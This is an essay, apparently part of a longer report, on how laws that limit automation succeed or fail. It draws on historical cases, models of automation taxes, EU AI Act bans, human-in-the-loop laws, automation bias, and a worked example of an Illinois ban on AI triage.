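People mostly obey a limit when others can see them break it. Anyone can see a customer holding a pump nozzle, a train with one person aboard or an empty driver's seat. But a saree does not show what kind of loom made it, and nobody overhears a chatbot comforting a user at home. Epstein argues that guilds drew the boundaries between trades by product rather than method because their inspectors could check only the product. India's reservation covers a method, weaving by hand, so officials have to visit the looms.

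People illegally used some machines even when the breach was easy to see. Gig mills were hard to hide, and Evelyn Ellis drove on public roads without the person walking ahead that the law required. Plenty of people must have seen these breaches and let them pass. Visibility helps most when somebody who sees the breach also loses by it. A conductor left off a train loses a shift, and a gas station owner who obeys a ban on self-service loses customers to one who doesn't. A therapist in Chicago may also lose clients to a chatbot, but she never learns which ones.

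Limits are also easier to enforce when there are few parties to watch, though this helps less than one might expect. New Jersey's gas stations are far easier to track than India's power looms. But Hollywood has only a few big studios, and the writers' guild still can't tell which scripts contain machine text. The Illinois therapy law may not apply to ChatGPT, even though a single company supplies it.

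### Work that can leave

How easily breaches could be seen explains fairly well whether people complied with a limit, but not whether the limit protected anyone. That depended more on whether the work could move. Drivers buy gasoline near where they drive, and grain from Kansas needs American track. But ribbon weaving could move cheaply to Basel, container packing to an inland depot, and filmed performances to a producer who had not signed an agreement.

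India's handloom reservation covers the whole country, but handloom employment still fell by almost half in about three decades. Buyers could switch to other cloth, such as plain fabric with a printed design, without going elsewhere to buy it. American railroads face a similar risk from trucks. A limit therefore has to cover close substitutes as well as territory, and the two-pilot rule comes nearest to doing both. Airlines can't easily escape it by basing themselves abroad, and no other form of transport crosses an ocean in a few hours.

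Employers can also respond by offering less. Long Beach's grocery stores stayed in town, but most closed their self-checkouts.

### The reason for a rule and the people behind it

A limit can last for decades after the safety or quality reason for it has gone, as New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline has. The reason matters most when an official body examines it. A presidential commission examined the need for railroad firemen in 1962, and a task force examined the need for flight engineers in 1981. Both jobs then gradually disappeared. Europe's aviation regulator studied leaving one pilot alone during the cruise, and its study favored keeping two. Parliament banned the gig mill but took no evidence on it until 1802, two and a half centuries later, and repealed the ban seven years after that.

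Most of the long-lived rules have powerful backers who gain from enforcement. Pilots, rail unions and dockworkers all defended theirs. Guilds needed such backers too. Epstein reports that Dutch guilds turned systematically to restrictive rules when the economy stagnated after the mid-seventeenth century, but only once their towns had approved.

The people who gain from a limit need not be workers. Lyon had no silk guild when a new silk loom appeared there in the seventeenth century, and Italian importers of silk cloth pressed their clients to reject the loom. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench incumbents and suppress experiments. The Illinois therapy law may be having this effect by accident, since the specialist app Ash blocked users in the state while the largest companies' general chatbots remained available there.

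Political power does not explain every case, however. Wiltshire's clothworkers had little influence in Parliament, but their riots delayed machines more effectively than Parliament's statute did. India's weavers number in the millions, yet the government halved the list of reserved articles in 1996 on the advice of the Act's advisory committee, according to the Ministry of Textiles' *Report of sub-committee for the issue of amendment of definition of "Handloom"* (2013). New Jersey's station owners turned against their ban, but it survived because voters had come to like it.

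### How much eight cases can prove

On this evidence, limits are obeyed mainly when people who would lose from a breach can see it happen, and they last mainly when they benefit powerful groups. Whether a limit protects jobs depends mainly on whether the work or the customers can go elsewhere.

That conclusion is tentative. Five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways, and eight cases can't cover them. The explanations also tend to occur together. A big railroad has fixed track, few competitors, a strong union and a plausible safety argument, and nobody can remove one of these to see what would happen without it.

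Laws that survive are also easier to notice. Most of the states that once banned self-service pumps dropped their bans long ago, but the famous bans are New Jersey's and Oregon's, which lasted longer. Spectacular failures attract attention too, so the cases here probably leave out dull rules that people obeyed for a few years and then dropped. They also leave out machines that nobody built because a ban made them unprofitable. Most outcomes had several causes. War hurt Basel's ribbon trade, synthetic cloth competed with handlooms, and streaming services were cutting back when Hollywood's writers lost jobs.

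### Limits that became prices

Several limits that began as bans, or as rules reserving work for people, ended as charges. East Coast dockworkers lost the rule that let them repack containers, but they still collect a royalty on each one. Virginia's port can use semi-automated cranes if it pays for enough operators, and an advertiser can use a synthetic performer if it pays a set fee. Other limits have worked like charges from the start. Airline passengers pay for the second pilot through their fares, and New Jersey's drivers pay for attendants at the pump.

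Employers and workers who can bargain with each other tend to replace a ban with a payment. Suppose a machine would save an employer $100,000 a year, and the workers it replaces would lose a total of $40,000 a year after finding other jobs. Any yearly payment between those amounts leaves both sides better off than a ban does. A union can negotiate that payment for its members, but legislators have no simple way to do so for scattered beneficiaries. This may be why payments have replaced bans in contracts more often than bans in statutes.

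The money does not always reach the people who lose the work. Container royalties go to today's ILA members, not to the thousands who never got a job on the docks.

### What delay is worth

Many limits only delayed a machine, and how much a delay helps depends partly on whether new people join the trade in the meantime. If a machine will replace everyone in a trade of 1,000 people, spread evenly by age over a 40-year career, a ten-year delay lets 250 of them retire first and a twenty-year delay lets 500. But if employers hire a young replacement for everyone who retires, 1,000 people will still lose their jobs when the machine arrives. The 1963 rail award and the West Coast dockworkers' pay guarantee covered only people already in the trade, whereas India's reservation protects anyone who takes up a handloom.

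A delay can also give workers time to move to other work. Economists have studied when that justifies slowing automation. If displaced workers could immediately find equally good jobs, or if the government could pay each of them exactly what they lost, slowing automation would only waste its benefits. Three well-known models start from the fact that neither is true, and each focuses on a different obstacle.

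Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, assume that displaced workers change occupations slowly and can't borrow against future earnings. A clerk whose pay collapses this year and recovers in ten years would like to borrow now and repay later, but can't. Firms deciding whether to automate weigh the present against the future at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly she needs money now. They therefore automate too fast, even from the standpoint of a government that doesn't care about equality.

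The best policy in Beraja and Zorzi's model is a tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Displaced workers gain as much as if their spending had risen by 0.8 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. For people who spend $40,000 a year, that is a gain of $320 for a displaced worker and a loss of $76 for other workers. Society as a whole gains 0.2 percent. An earlier draft (Beraja and Zorzi 2022) put that gain at about 4 percent, so its size is less certain than its direction.

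*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) calls for a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on automating routine work during the first decade, which governments would then phase out. In the model, the tax would turn a loss of 1 to 3 percent for routine workers into no loss or a gain of up to 1 percent. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7 percent of people in routine jobs leave them each year, a rate at which half would still be there after 25 years. The model would call for no tax if governments could send money only to the people whom machines displaced, but officials can't tell who lost a job to a machine and who lost one for some other reason. The paper cites evidence that for each dollar of earnings Americans lost to foreign competition, a program meant to help those workers paid out less than one cent more.

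*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) assumes that people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. In this model, a robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine workers and others, so the government can support routine workers more generously without tempting high earners to cut their hours and claim the same help. In the paper's 2020 revision, the best tax is 5.1 percent in the first decade, 2.2 percent in the second, 0.6 percent in the third and zero after that, because the workers who could not switch have retired and younger people can choose other occupations.

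### Why a small tax is not a ban

These models support modest, temporary taxes, which restrict machines much less than most task limits do. Suppose firms could install 100 machines, the first saving $1 a day, the second $2, and so on up to $100. A tax of $5 a day on each machine would stop the five least useful ones, losing $15 in savings, and raise $475 from the rest. A ban would lose all $5,050 in savings and raise nothing.

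Lehr and Restrepo similarly argue that a tax mostly discourages machines that were barely worth using, while slower technological progress makes every machine less productive and brings in no revenue. They find no gain from slower progress in automating routine jobs, even without a tax.

By that standard, a royalty resembles a tax, because it moves money between people. A crew requirement that keeps an unneeded worker beside a machine is more like slower progress, because it uses up the worker's time. It can also cost much more than the taxes in the models. The 36 new cranes in Norfolk cost nearly $150 million, so a 7 percent tax on the purchase would be about $10.5 million. If the port needs 24 extra operators on each of two shifts, employing them will cost that much every 21 months.

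A union has one advantage over the governments in these models because it usually knows who its members are. The West Coast dockworkers' fund paid registered longshoremen directly, which is close to the targeted aid that would make a tax unnecessary.

### What delay costs

Delaying automation means people get its output, convenience or safety later. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two paths to the same final amount of automation. On the slow path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, the most the retraining system can handle. On the fast path, adoption takes 4.4 years and the peak is more than three times as high. Displaced workers wait longer for retraining, and 26 percent of them leave the labor force, compared with 8 percent on the slow path.

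The fast path is still better overall if the technology raises labor productivity by more than 7.2 percent, or 12 percent if time outside work is given no value. But this calculation counts a dollar equally whoever receives it, so a large total gain could coexist with hundreds of thousands of people who never work again.

Other models disagree about whether to tax automation. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), competing firms automate too much because laid-off workers spend less and each firm bears only part of the lost sales. With ten equal firms, the other nine bear nine-tenths of the sales lost through one firm's layoffs. Only a tax on automation fully corrects this, while retraining corrects part of it and a basic income corrects none. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) supports taxing AI once cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. *Optimal Taxation in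 the Automation Era* (2026) puts the best robot tax at zero in its baseline case, but that model covers only the long run, when the temporary taxes would have ended anyway.

All of these models leave out benefits that matter in some of the eight cases. If driverless vehicles would prevent even one in twenty of the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, each year of delay would mean about 2,000 more deaths. Lehr and Restrepo also assume that later users of a technology learn nothing from early ones. Where later users do learn from early ones, firms may already be adopting the technology too slowly.

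Rebelo and colleagues also point out that governments would be tempted to extend a temporary limit. Each decade, a longer tax would help a new group of routine workers, including some who chose the occupation because they expected protection. India's Supreme Court said in 1993 that the handloom reservation was not meant to be permanent, but the reservation is still in force.

Ending an old protection abruptly can also do harm. Lehr and Restrepo apply their formulas to Colombia, which cut its tariffs sharply in the early 1990s. They calculate that Colombia should have kept a quarter of the original tariffs after ten years, because workers left the protected industries at only about 3 percent a year. The 1963 arbitrators phased out the railroad fireman's job more simply, by letting long-serving men stay until they retired.

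## Which conditions hold for AI

A task limit has the best chance of working when five conditions hold. People who would lose from a breach can see it, there are few parties to watch, the work can't easily go elsewhere, the reason for the rule is sound when examined, and powerful groups want it enforced. How many of these conditions hold for AI depends heavily on the task. A ban on AI at a hospital's front desk could meet most of them, while a limit on what a chatbot may tell someone at home meets almost none.

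### One machine, thousands of tasks

A town could protect its ribbon weavers by forbidding the ribbon loom, because the loom could only weave ribbon. A general-purpose model can draft a lease, read a scan and plan a lesson, so forbidding it to protect one trade would take it away from everyone else too. Lawmakers have to forbid a particular use instead. A forbidden use can be harder to detect than a forbidden loom, because someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes may leave no evidence.

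Most AI use is private, and the results often look like human work. A discharge summary written by a model can read like a nurse's, much as a saree made on a power loom can pass for a handwoven one. With an open-weight model, a regulator also has no company it could order to stop.

Asking employers to report their own use of AI has not helped much. New York added a question about AI to the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs. By October 2025 no employer had named AI as a reason, Bloomberg Government reported. A recruiting firm that tracks layoff announcements had counted about 17,000 job cuts that year attributed to AI or automation.

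### Who can still see a breach

If an employer such as a hospital or school replaces staff with software, the people who lose shifts will know and can complain to a union or licensing board. Employers therefore have good reason to obey a law that binds them. Violations are much less likely to be caught when a worker quietly uses a chatbot to finish early, since the worker saves time and the employer gets the work it wanted.

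Institutions that pay for work or act on it can check who did it, as pharmacies and courts already do for licensed professionals. Physical sites such as roads and grocery stores are easy to watch too.

A handful of large developers supply the models that most people use, so they seem the easiest parties to watch, but they often can't tell what an answer is for. A question about chest pain could come from a frightened patient, a nursing student or a clinic's software for sorting patients. Only the clinic would be breaking a ban on AI triage, and the model might answer all three the same way. A rule for developers works better when the output is unlawful no matter who asks for it.

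### Ten banned uses in Europe

The European Union has just added two bans of this sort to its AI Act, which had prohibited eight uses of AI since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems that generate realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

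These bans are hard to avoid by relabeling a product. A company may not sell a system that it intends for making such images. It also may not sell a general system without adequate safeguards if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make them with little technical work. Calling an image generator an art tool doesn't exempt it. The Illinois therapy law is easier to avoid, since a chatbot may fall outside it if it isn't presented as a therapist.

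The regulation suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output. Companies must also respond to reports of misuse, but only with measures reasonable given how they released the model. That concession matters for open-weight models, because a company can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

A therapy ban would be hard to write this way. A filter can recognize a nude image fairly well, but one that blocked every comforting reply would ruin the chatbot for ordinary conversation. The new bans are also close to product bans, since the images do harm however people make them.

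Among the older eight, the ban on inferring the emotions of employees or students is closer to a task limit, because a teacher may still judge by eye whether a pupil is bored. It has exceptions for medical and safety uses. The Act also forbids software that predicts crimes solely by profiling people, though police may use software to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. Other bans cover social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. None of the ten bans is meant to save jobs. A company that breaks any of them faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

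### Work that can cross a border

Text and images cost even less to transport than ribbon did. If a state forbade its advertising agencies to use AI, their clients could hire an agency elsewhere. Work stays in the state if it has to be done where a patient or a building is.

Some work could move abroad, but the people paying for it can refuse to pay if it does. Radiologists read scans on screens, so American hospitals can send night scans to doctors in other time zones. Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, generally doesn't pay for services performed abroad, so hospitals that use overseas radiologists tend to treat those readings as preliminary and have a doctor in the United States make the final one. Insurers could likewise refuse to pay for final readings by AI. A person would then still make the final reading, though a machine could do much of the work before that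 person saw the scan.

Customers can also leave a regulated provider. If the law requires a clinic to have people answer routine questions and the wait is two days, many patients will ask a chatbot at home.

### Four kinds of human-in-the-loop law

American legislators have often chosen to keep a person involved in a decision instead of banning the software. Mishal Khan sorts these "human-in-the-loop" laws and bills into four kinds in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council.

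| Kind | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | A person takes some part in the decision | Virginia's 2025 law on critical criminal justice decisions |
| Worker in command | The worker can reject or override the software | A federal bill for health workers and a California bill for critical infrastructure |
| Independent evaluation | The person gathers evidence beyond the software's recommendation | A California bill on hiring and firing and a Washington State bill on school discipline |
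| Protected tasks | Software may not do certain tasks | Texas's 2025 law on denying health benefits and an Illinois nursing bill |

The Illinois bill names the tasks it would protect, including nursing assessments, care plans, triage, and decisions to admit, discharge or transfer a patient.

A 2026 Washington State law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health insurance benefit, while Texas prohibits the use of algorithms in denials. The Texas rule is stricter as written, but an insurer might try to get around it by letting software approve the easy claims and sending only the rest to its doctors. The doctors would know that the software had not approved those claims, which comes close to a recommendation to deny them.

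The simple review laws are the easiest to satisfy without changing anything. They require "involvement," "oversight" or "meaningful review" but seldom define how much. Khan points out that under some bills, a company that has a person review a document no longer has to disclose that AI produced it, so a quick glance can be enough to avoid disclosure.

A right to override software also does little for a worker whose manager counts the overrides. An earlier version of California's infrastructure bill would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept the model's recommendations, but the later version that Khan describes is narrower.

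### Do reviewers catch errors?

All the limits except outright bans depend on people noticing when a machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, makes errors harder to notice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 of 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could use or ignore a chatbot's advice. Half of the physicians got sound advice throughout, while the others got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians with sound advice scored about 85 percent and the others 73 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, bad advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

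Seeing the results of a bad recommendation may not help either. Digital Health Insights reported on a 2026 study in which doctors decided whether to give an invented treatment to patients whom an AI had classed as more or less sensitive to it. The classes were meaningless, because the treatment worked equally well for everyone in one experiment and did nothing in another. The doctors could see who had recovered, but they kept trusting the AI's classes and didn't notice when the treatment was useless. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

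Experience helps people somewhat in catching an AI's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced graded about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 percent and about 45 percent.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which clinicians deferred to an AI more often if they saw its answer before forming their own.

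These experiments included far more errors than a good system would make. But rare errors are harder to catch. AHRQ, a US government health agency, warns that people monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable and may become less vigilant over time. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a related effect in 2005 when they asked people to look for a target in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

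Human review can become less useful as machines improve, because reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers spend five minutes on each decision, or 833 hours in total, and catch half of the errors, so they spend about eight hours per error caught. A better version of the software gets only 20 wrong. The reviewers now rarely see an error and catch only a quarter of them, so they spend 167 hours per error caught. If they also mistakenly overrule 1 percent of the correct decisions, they add about 100 errors while removing five.

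In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But people working with AI did better than people alone, so human review may be worthwhile where the machine is the weaker of the two.

### When review is a formality

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If a rule requires only a physician's review, an insurer could argue that even reviews this brief comply.

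The reviewer may also end up with the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that collapses to absorb the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver's job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself, a kind of task people do badly. Prosecutors accused her of watching a television show on her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

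One of the California bills that Khan describes would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This seems fair to the workers, but it would take away one of their reasons to check its output carefully. If the employer were liable instead, it would have a reason to give reviewers enough time.

Regulators could also test reviewers. Airport security agencies insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An insurance regulator could add 50 wrong denials to every 1,000 that doctors review, and fine the insurer if the doctors catch fewer than 40 of them. Reviewers could also be required to decide before they see the software's answer, but that would save little labor, and the employer may have bought the software to save labor.

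### Europe's oversight duty

The EU has more detailed rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border control.

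The oversight duty concerns what reviewers can do, not how many errors they catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess this. An employer could show an auditor that its staff had taken a course on automation bias, but that wouldn't prove they could oversee the system, since the physicians in Pakistan had also been trained.

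These duties do not apply yet, because the 2026 regulation postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley says the delay occurred because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff in AI, so employers no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

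### How long the safety reason will last

A task limit justified by the quality of human work is hard to defend once a machine does the job better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of language models outperforming physicians in gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests and recommending treatment. Some of these comparisons used simulated exams, which are easier for a machine than treating patients in a crowded ward. Still, a law that requires a doctor's decision because doctors make fewer mistakes may lose its justification within a few years.

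Other reasons for legal limits do not depend on accuracy. A defendant may want a judge to decide on bail even if software is better at predicting who will flee, because a judge can listen to an explanation and has to answer for the decision. Virginia's law on criminal justice decisions is easier to defend on those grounds than a rule about reading scans.

### Supporters, opponents and Washington

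Unions and professional associations support many of these laws, but they don't always win. In 2025 California's governor vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act," which would have restricted automated decisions about managing staff.

The federal government has been a stronger opponent. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems but exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. Most of the laws Khan describes would have been at risk. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

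President Trump then tried to act without Congress, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reviews the attempts. An executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override rules like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. No court had ruled on this by late November.

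The threat may have worked anyway. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

Proposals in Congress to limit state AI laws have become narrower. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January 2027.

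Most task limits would survive any of the 2026 bills because they bind the hospital, insurer or therapist that uses AI, not the company that trains the model. A state law ordering developers to stop their models from doing a certain task would have been much less likely to survive under the June draft.

### Steering AI toward helping workers

Some economists would rather influence which machines companies build. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. One AI tool they imagine for aircraft maintenance would guide anybody with a screwdriver through a repair, so an airline would no longer need trained mechanics. A pro-worker tool would instead analyze a mechanic's photographs and data, recommend tests and fill in the paperwork, leaving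 the mechanic to handle harder problems.

They divide new technology into five types, according to whether it:

- makes workers better at their current tasks;
- makes machines better at theirs;
- automates tasks;
- lets less expert workers do experts' tasks;
- creates new tasks for people.

Acemoglu and colleagues think only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, and they argue that companies invest too little in it. Managers may automate to weaken a union or to shift money from high wages to shareholders, even if productivity falls. The American tax code also favors software and equipment over hiring. Acemoglu and colleagues would even out those taxes, use government spending on health care and education to encourage better tools, and loosen licensing so that, for example, nurse practitioners with AI could do more of doctors' work.

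The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it makes workers more capable but their expertise less valuable. Schools did the same to literacy, which earned people more when few could read and write, but nobody objects to universal education on those grounds. Gans also asks what the market is failing to price, as it failed to price pollution, and he sees no clear link between the paper's answers and the policies it lists.

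AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) agrees with him and adds that governments are bad at predicting how a technology will affect jobs. Cash machines, which seemed likely to replace bank tellers, made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and gave tellers other work.

Gans is right that "pro-worker" can hide a choice between workers. If AI let 100 nurse practitioners do more of the work of 100 doctors, the nurses' pay might rise from $130,000 to $150,000 while the doctors' fell from $250,000 to $220,000. The nurses would gain $2 million in total, the doctors would lose $3 million, and patients would probably pay less.

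Gans's argument about market failure is less convincing, because the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on machines is a specific distortion that a government could correct. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent.

The case for steering also assumes that AI will usually be more useful working with an expert than replacing one. Acemoglu and colleagues doubted in February 2026 that AI would soon match people at all tasks, but the medical results make the assumption riskier.

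Steering avoids the enforcement problem because nobody has to catch companies using prohibited machines. But it doesn't guarantee any particular worker's job, so a nurse who fears losing hers next year would be better protected by a ban, if the ban worked.

### A ban on AI triage

Suppose Illinois passed the part of its nursing bill that forbids AI to triage patients (sort them by how urgently they need care) and applied it to every employer of nurses.

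**Can people who lose from a breach see it?** Nurses would notice at once if a hospital replaced the triage nurse with a kiosk, and they would have good reason to complain. It would be harder to detect a nurse simply confirming a score suggested by software, and the law would need to specify whether that is allowed. The hospital's records could show that the software is doing the triage, for example if nurses accept its score within three seconds in 99 percent of cases.

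**Are there few parties to watch?** Illinois already licenses and inspects its roughly 200 hospitals. Clinics and telephone advice lines would add many more employers, but still far fewer than the power loom sheds India has to inspect.

**Can the work leave the state?** In-person triage would stay in Illinois because someone with chest pain goes to the nearest emergency department. Telephone triage could move to an out-of-state call center that uses AI, unless Illinois applied its rule to anyone advising its residents, as New Jersey does with telehealth licenses. Illinois could do little about patients who ask a chatbot whether they need to go to the hospital.

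**Will the safety reason last?** This is the ban's weakest point. Dana Sax and colleagues (2023) studied 5.3 million emergency visits at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California and found that the triage score was wrong in about a third of them. Most errors rated patients as more urgent than they were, but 3.3 percent of patients were rated as less urgent than they were. If software cut that share to 2.3 percent, a department with 40,000 visits a year would underrate 400 fewer patients. Under a ban, Illinois hospitals could not find out whether software can do this. The EU classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, so hospitals there will be able to use them under the oversight rules.

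**Do powerful groups want it enforced?** Nurses' unions are large and well organized, and the public trusts nurses. Hospitals would probably oppose the ban, especially if they were short of staff. A shortage of attendants turned New Jersey's gas station owners against a rule they had long supported.

Hospitals would therefore probably obey the ban, at least at the front desk, and compliance would not cost much. Keeping one triage nurse on duty around the clock at $60 an hour, including benefits, costs about $526,000 a year, or $13 for each of 40,000 visits. The risk is that the state would be paying for worse triage without knowing it. A human-review rule could reduce that risk if the nurse scored each patient before seeing the software's score and a second nurse looked at the patient whenever the two scores differed. Hospitals would save no labor, but after a year the state would know how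 often the nurse and the software had each been right.
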